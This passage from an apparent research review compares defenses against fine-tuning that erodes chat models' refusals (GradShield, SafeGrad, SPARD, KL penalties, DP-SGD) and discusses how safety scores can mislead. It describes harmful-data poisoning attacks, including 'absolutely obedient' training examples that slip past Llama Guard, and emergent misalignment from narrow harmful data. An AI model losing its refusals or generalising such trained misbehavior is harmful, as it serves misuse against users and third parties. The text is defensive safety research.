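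The program calculates the scores at the original model's weights. Hu and colleagues found that a single harmful request was enough to define s. Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training. GradShield first fine-tunes on all the data and filters only if the resulting model fails a safety test. It then sets a cutoff from the distribution of scores, retrains on the remaining examples and repeats the process if necessary.

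In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 added examples.

| Added examples | No defense | Llama Guard filter | Mixing in safety examples | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 98% | 7% | 93% | 1% |
| Toxic conversations | 16% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Training the model to be absolutely obedient | 75% | 53% | 8% | 1% |

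The obedience examples contain no openly harmful content, which is probably why a text classifier like Llama Guard missed much of the danger. In all three cases, the GradShield model's summaries scored about as well as the undefended model's.

Filtering was less effective when more of the data was harmful. When half of a 1,000-example dataset was harmful, the attack success rate was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after two. When 90% was harmful, it was still 25% after two rounds. DP-SGD, by contrast, barely weakened a planted trigger once bad examples made up 5% of the data, though a planted trigger isn't directly comparable to a model losing its refusals.

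### Changing an update's direction

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, leave every example in the batch and change the direction of the combined update. At each step the program calculates the average gradient u of the user's data and the gradient a of a safety loss. The safety loss measures how far the model's predictions on 100 harmful requests have moved from the aligned model's. If u · a is negative, following u would increase the safety loss, so the program replaces u with

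u′ = u − (u · a / ‖a‖²) · a

This removes the part of u that opposes a. If there is no conflict, u stays the same. In either case, the program then adds the safety gradient to the update.

If u = (3, −4) and a = (1, 2), their dot product is 3 − 8 = −5 and the squared length of a is 5, so u′ = (3, −4) + (1, 2) = (4, −2). The dot product of u′ and a is zero, so to a first approximation the step no longer affects safety, and it keeps 89% of its length. Clipping u at C = 1 instead gives (0.6, −0.8), which reduces the push against safety from 5 to 1. But the clipped step still points in the same harmful direction and is only shorter by a factor of five, so a learning rate five times higher would restore the full push against safety.

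The table compares projection and clipping for the same safety gradient.

| User gradient | Clipped at C = 1 | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −4): long, conflicts with safety | (0.6, −0.8) | (4, −2) |
| (0.3, −0.4): short, conflicts with safety | (0.3, −0.4) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| (8, 6): long, no conflict | (0.8, 0.6) | (8, 6) |

Clipping leaves the short harmful gradient unchanged and cuts the long harmless one by 90%, because it depends only on a gradient's length, which does not indicate whether the update harms safety. Clipping is useful when harmful gradients also happen to be long, as they were for the terse examples in Dolly.

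Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B-IT with LoRA, using 1,000 film-review examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The average attack success rate was 49.4% with ordinary training, 11.7% with the best of the other defenses, and 4.0% with SafeGrad. Accuracy was only slightly lower with SafeGrad than with ordinary training, at 93.7% compared with 94.3%. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary training.

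The method may do less for harmless data. The cosine between the user and safety gradients was −0.16 when all the data were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. When the gradients don't conflict, the projection removes nothing, but harmless fine-tuning can still weaken refusals. The added safety gradient might prevent that, and so might the projection if a conflict appeared later in training, as it does in the two-weight model of drift.

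Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, correct the weights after each step instead of changing the step beforehand. The program takes an ordinary step on the user's data and then measures the loss ℓ on a refusal example. If ℓ is above a limit κ, the program moves the weights against the gradient h of that loss, by

min( (ℓ − κ)/‖h‖², ρ ) · h

The fraction is the smallest correction that would bring the loss back to κ if the loss were linear. The cap ρ, which sets what the paper calls the trust-region radius, keeps the correction from becoming too large. Unlike a clipping threshold, ρ limits the correction rather than the user's update.

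In the experiments, κ was 0.2 and ρ equaled the learning rate of 0.00005. If the refusal loss were 0.5, the cap would apply unless h were longer than about 77. Many corrections were therefore probably ordinary small training steps on a refusal, which the program took only when the loss was too high. Removing the cap lowered the average ASR from 9.5% to 5.0% but lowered math accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%.

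Chen and colleagues also compared SPARD with SafeGrad. They fine-tuned with LoRA on math problems plus harmful examples equal to 10% of the math data, and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over four harmful datasets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.9% | 91.4% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% | 71.8% |
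| SPARD | 9.5% | 12.1% |

SafeGrad did far worse here than in its paper, which reported an average ASR of 5.8% for the same Qwen model after fine-tuning on film reviews. This isn't a strict replication, because the judges and training settings differed and the harmful data came only partly from the same source. The gap still suggests that removing the conflicting direction is less dependable than the original results implied, perhaps because a safety gradient represents only the safety examples used to compute it.

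SPARD's results also depend on which refusals it uses. It picks refusals that resemble the user's data but differ from one another. When the researchers picked them at random instead, Qwen's ASR rose from 9.5% to 15.9%. The pool of refusals came from the same four collections as the harmful training examples and the test requests. A company is unlikely to have refusals that match the harmful data it encounters so closely.

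### Emergent misalignment and the cost of staying close

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to prevent it during training. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, and asked it 24 general questions. A judge model marked which answers were coherent but misaligned.

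Ordinary fine-tuning gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time, averaged over the four datasets. A KL penalty, which adds to the loss when the model's predictions on the fine-tuning data move away from the original model's, cut this to 1.6%. A similar penalty on the model's internal activations left the rate at 18.8%. Whether staying close to the original model protects its behavior evidently depends on how one measures closeness.

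The KL penalty seems to block learning mainly when the right answer contradicts what the model already does. Kaczér and colleagues made up algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the simplest version with swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0% to 30%, but with the KL penalty it stayed at 0%. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on math problems, the penalty lowered the score by three points.

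Like clipping, the KL penalty restrains harmful and harmless changes alike. Two of the other methods use information about misbehavior to be more selective:

- **Persona vectors** add a direction associated with an "evil" personality to the model's activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way. The misalignment rate fell to 0.8%. In reinforcement learning, however, a strong version left math accuracy at 38.3%, compared with 66.3% before training and 90.7% after ordinary training.
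- **Selected interleaving** mixes in 5% of ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predict their answers much worse than an aligned model does. The misalignment rate fell to 1.0%, and the model learned the swapped operators as well as it did in ordinary training.

Each of these figures except those for reinforcement learning comes from a single run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

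Per-example clipping may not help with emergent misalignment, because all the examples in these datasets push toward misbehavior and there is no well-behaved majority for clipping to favor. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and others that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment confined to one subject. If so, limiting how far the weights can move might even favor the broader and more dangerous change.

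### Adding a safety reference to private training

DP-SGD has no safety reference, but a developer could add one. If the safety data are public, how easy this is depends on whether the safety method handles each private example separately.

The constrained token loss would work in private training without modification. It changes an example's gradient using only that example, the aligned model and the current model, so the program can still clip the gradient and add noise. Projection would also work if it came after the noise, because differential privacy allows any further processing that doesn't use the private data again. A conflict between the update and the safety gradient can still be detectable after the noise is added. With C = 1, σ = 0.6 and batches of 1,024, the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of about 0.0006. A clipped average of length 0.1 with a cosine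 of −0.05 to the safety gradient would have a component of 0.005 against that gradient, over eight times the noise's standard deviation.

Antibody and GradShield are harder to combine with DP-SGD. Removing one example from a batch changes Antibody's weights for all the others, so the sum of the gradients could change by more than C. GradShield's cutoff depends on every example's score, and each round of retraining would use more of the privacy budget. If the developer fixed the cutoff in advance, it would not depend on the scores.

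Each row in the table below compares ordinary fine-tuning with one method on the same data. The tests used different requests and judges, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it limits | Safety reference | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Length of each example's gradient | None | No direct test on refusals |
| Constrained token loss | Change in the first few tokens | Aligned model | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful examples: ASR 88.9% to 4.6% (25.2% in a later test) |
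| Antibody | Weight of each example | Refusals and harmful answers | Llama-2-7B, math with 20% harmful: ASR 23.9% to 1.2% |
| GradShield | Presence of each example | One harmful request, plus a safety test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summaries plus 100 harmful: ASR 98% to 1% |
| SafeGrad | Direction of the batch's update | Aligned model and 100 harmful requests | Gemma-3-4B-IT, reviews with 5% to 25% harmful: ASR 49.4% to 4.0% |
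| SPARD | Loss on refusals after each step | Refusals similar to the user's data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, math plus 10% harmful: ASR 87.9% to 9.5% |
| KL penalty | Change in predictions on the new data | Original model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, narrow harmful data: misaligned answers 18.8% to 1.6% |

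## Telling preserved refusals apart from reduced learning

Searches of arXiv and the web up to early December 2026 found no study that measured an aligned chat model's refusals before and after fine-tuning with DP-SGD, though other search terms might turn one up. Even a direct test could mislead, since a privately trained model might keep refusing only because it has learned less.

### What studies of private fine-tuning measure

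Private fine-tuning of chat models is practical enough for a public tutorial. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) uses JAX Privacy, the company's library for private training, to fine-tune an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters to summarize dialogues at ε = 4. The run makes three passes over 14,732 examples in batches of 1,024, or only about 43 updates.

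The main measure is ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words between a model's summary and a reference summary. The original model scored 0.341, ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.512 and private fine-tuning 0.487, so the private run achieved about 85% of the ordinary run's gain. The tutorial also reports two related overlap scores, tracks loss and accuracy on validation dialogues, and prints one sample summary. It doesn't test harmful requests, which is an important omission because ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR above 20% in the tests of the constrained token loss.

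The tutorial's clipping threshold is only 0.001, but Adam largely cancels it, and the learning rate of 0.003 is fairly high.

Other studies of private fine-tuning have concentrated on leakage. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) measures performance on the new task, extraction of training data, and membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether an example was in the training set. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) is more relevant because it tests four noise levels on Llama models and compares Llama-3.1-8B with an aligned version, but both of its experiments measure how much private data the models leak.

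A single refusal test at a given privacy budget might not be conclusive either. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with the same ε and δ but different DP-SGD settings could memorize significantly different amounts of their data. Refusals might also vary with those settings.

### Equal steps and equal accuracy

In an invented example, two copies of a chat model start with 50% accuracy on a new task and an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. One copy gets ordinary fine-tuning and the other private fine-tuning.

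| Steps | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary ASR | Private accuracy | Private ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 6% | 58% | 4% |
| 200 | 78% | 10% | 64% | 7% |
| 400 | 82% | 16% | 70% | 10% |

After 400 steps, the private model looks safer, with an ASR of 10% compared with 16% for the ordinary model. But the private model has reached only 70% accuracy, and the ordinary model had an ASR of 6% when it reached that accuracy at step 100. A developer who needs 70% accuracy would therefore get a safer model by stopping the ordinary run at step 100.

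Researchers often compare models after the same number of training steps. *Safety Offset Learning* compares models after 300 LoRA updates, and extends some runs to 1,000 to check whether the damage lasts. It makes no general claim that the models stay equally useful. The Gemma tutorial also compares models at equal steps. To add a fair refusal test to it, a researcher would need to test the ordinary model both when its ROUGE-1 score passed 0.487 and at the end of training.

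Vishnubhotla and colleagues show with real data how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. They tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts LoRA's weight changes after training. If a change differs too much from the alignment direction, which AsFT also uses, SafeLoRA projects the change onto that direction. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on grade-school math.

| Model | Math accuracy | Harmful answers |
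|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had learned little math, so it may have given few harmful answers because it learned less. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was almost as accurate as LoRA and still gave fewer than half as many harmful answers, so reduced learning can't explain that difference. On science questions, however, SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint was 4.1 points less accurate than LoRA's and gave more harmful answers, 6.7% against 3.6%.

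Matching accuracy is also difficult because researchers can match the ordinary run to a less accurate private run by stopping it early or by lowering its learning rate, and these may not give equally safe models. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety was generally worst in the first two epochs, so stopping early could leave the ordinary model at its least safe point and make private training look safer by comparison. But in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness rose or stayed level as training continued. Plotting ASR against accuracy for every checkpoint, with both kinds of control, would avoid depending on one stopping point.

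A privately trained model could match an ordinarily trained one on the new task and still have lost more of its refusals, because noise can remove refusals faster than it reduces general usefulness. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to a chat model's weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, the model's refusals had disappeared, while its general usefulness was declining only slowly.

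### What ordinary training settings do to refusals

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the damage blamed on harmless data comes from poorly chosen training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, batches of 16 to 256, and up to 20 steps of gradient accumulation, which combines gradients from several batches before each update. They trained for more epochs when the settings slowed learning. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation generally produced safer models.

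The best settings lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 16.0% to 4.6% on Dolly and from 18.5% to 8.1% on Alpaca. In a separate test of training length, the ASR stayed high at a learning rate of 0.00005, but at 0.00002 it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% while usefulness stayed similar.

Their measure of usefulness could miss reduced learning. MT-Bench measures general instruction following, which a chat model can already do before fine-tuning, so a run that barely changed the model could score well. The problem is clearer in their test on ten examples that train a model to be absolutely obedient. Ordinary training raised the ASR to 45.8%, while the best settings left it at zero. This is good for safety, but it also means the model did not learn the obedience the examples were meant to train.

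Kim and colleagues also compared several ways to limit the model's movement. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly. WildJailbreak contains both disguised harmful requests and complicated harmless ones.

| Method | AdvBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Best settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
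| LoRA | 3.7% | 44.4% | 73.3% |
| Gradient clipping | 9.6% | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Weight averaging | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0% |

In Kim and colleagues' results, clipping cut the attack success rate on AdvBench by 6.3 points, but it also cut the score on harmless prompts by 7.1 points. They don't describe the clipping as per-example, so it was probably batch clipping, as in the comparison by Bach and colleagues.

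Weight averaging did best in this table. At each step t, the program updates a running average of the weights:

average ← η · average + (1 − η) · current weights

Here η is the weight given to the old average, not the learning rate. With η = 0.25, the attack success rate on Dolly was 2.7%. With η = 0.4, it was zero, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.33 to 3.29.

The formula doesn't explain these results well. At η = 0.25, the original model's share of the average drops below 0.1% after five steps, so the average should be almost identical to the latest weights. ASR fell from 16.0% to 10.2% even at η = 0.01, which should change almost nothing. The code may do something else, such as feeding the average back into training, which would shorten every step by a quarter at η = 0.25. The result is still worth testing in private training, because the DP-SGD guarantee covers all the intermediate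 weights and averaging them uses no extra privacy budget.

Private training changes several of these settings at once. It uses large batches and high learning rates, and often LoRA. In tests by Kim and colleagues, models trained with large batches or LoRA tended to be safer, while those trained with high learning rates tended to be less safe. Comparing a private run with a typical ordinary run would therefore mix the effects of clipping and noise with those of batch size and learning rate. The Gemma tutorial avoids this by using the same settings for both runs, which Ramesh and colleagues did not do in their study of hallucination. Shared settings may suit only one of the methods, so a second ordinary run with its own tuned settings would also be useful.

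The choice of data matters as much. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, the attack success rate was zero. A private run on such data would preserve refusals as well as an ordinary run does, so the test would provide no information about clipping.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues varied the LoRA rank (16 or 64) and the choice of layers to adapt across 80 runs, but not the learning rate or batch size. The results depended heavily on the starting model. Among the most accurate LoRA checkpoints, Llama-3.2-1B's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.4% to between 10.7% and 17.1%, depending on which of the four tasks with checkable answers it was trained on. Qwen-3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on math.

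Better settings probably can't prevent all the damage, given the general drift that Guo and colleagues found. But the results of Kim and colleagues indicate that settings alone can change an ASR by ten points or more, so a difference of that size between a private and an ordinary run may not come from privacy.

### How safety scores can mislead

Some differences in ASR are due to chance. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with five random seeds, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled after four epochs ranged from 73% to 82%. These tests used a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to the answers. Repeated tests of one saved model also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. DP-SGD adds another source of random variation because its noise differs from run to run.

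The number of requests also limits precision. With the 440 requests that Fraser and colleagues used, an ASR of 10% has a 95% margin of about 3 points in either direction from sampling error alone. Showing that private training improved the ASR by two or three points would require several seeds and more requests.

Different tests can also show changes in opposite directions. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on math, it gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one list of requests and more on another. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of answers that Llama Guard marked harmful fell during training on Alpaca, while the share that complied with the request rose. Both results can be correct because a model can comply with a request without giving a harmful answer.

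Garbled answers cause a more serious problem. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter targets, the model began to answer harmful requests with single letters too. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe. The most accurate checkpoint scored 48.7% harmful, up from 27.0%, but much of the increase came from the model losing its ability to write an answer. Searching for refusal phrases would also misclassify these answers as harmful, because a lone "C" contains no refusal.

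A judge that looks for useful harmful detail may err in the opposite direction, because it would find none in a garbled answer and would probably mark it safe. Qi and colleagues found that training for more epochs did not always raise the harmfulness rate they measured, and suggested that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests. Garbled text can make a private model look either more or less safe than it is, depending on the judge.

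This matters especially for private fine-tuning because so many of its experiments train on one-word labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers to safety questions. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to another language model, in their case GPT-2, and a high value can indicate that the text is incoherent. A simpler addition would be to count refusals, compliant answers and incoherent answers separately.

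A model can also have a low ASR because it refuses too much, and one that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. XSTest checks for this with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions that use violent words innocently, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses XSTest to choose among 108 combinations of learning rate, epochs and batch size for safety training on 1,200 examples, scoring each model on both unsafe answers and excessive refusal. A test of private fine-tuning could measure both before and after training. If clipping preserved refusals selectively, the ASR would stay low without a rise in refusals of harmless prompts.

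### When the training that teaches refusals is private

Reduced learning has the opposite effect if the model learns to refuse from the private data. Developers often train models to refuse using people's preferences between pairs of answers, and those preferences can reveal personal opinions. Clipping and noise may then leave the model less safe, because it learns less from the preferences.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, let m be a constant times the difference between two changes since the start of training: the change in the log probability of the preferred answer and that of the rejected one. The loss is

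log(1 + e^(−m))

At the start m is zero, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Training lowers the loss by making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied DP-SGD to direct preference optimization in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, using ε = 16, a weak privacy guarantee. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for one epoch on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 161,000 dialogues with preferences for helpful and harmless answers.

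| Measure on test pairs | DP-SGD | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (0.693 before training) | 0.688 | 0.62 |
| Average m | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Pairs with m above zero | 55% | 64% |

DP-SGD achieved only about 7% of the reduction in loss that ordinary training achieved. Clipping thresholds of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 made no clear difference. Raising the threshold reduces clipping but adds noise, so this doesn't show whether clipping or noise limited learning. Jiang and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.0000005 and a batch size of 64 for all their experiments. Both are low for private training and may also have limited learning.

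Jiang and colleagues' PrivDPO protects only which answer a person preferred and treats the text as public. It multiplies each pair's loss by a random factor that averages 1, with no clipping. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 judged the PrivDPO-trained Qwen model's answers better than those of the same model trained with ordinary DPO in 48.7% of comparisons. This ε isn't comparable to one for DP-SGD, because PrivDPO protects much less. GPT-4.1 also judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a model could win by being more helpful while refusing less.

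Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, also used a combined measure. They trained Llama-8B, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat on preferences with private versions of several optimizers, then had a reward model score answers to 300 prompts from a pool covering facts, reasoning, summaries and creative writing. We would learn little about refusals from those scores. Their printed algorithm clips the gradient of the whole batch, so if the code matches it, the results don't concern per-example clipping.

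*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) measures harmlessness separately, on two small Gemma models. It varies how much of the preference data teaches the model not to reveal made-up personal identifiers. But it uses ordinary DPO with no formal privacy guarantee, so its harmlessness scores show the effect of the data's content, not of clipping or noise.
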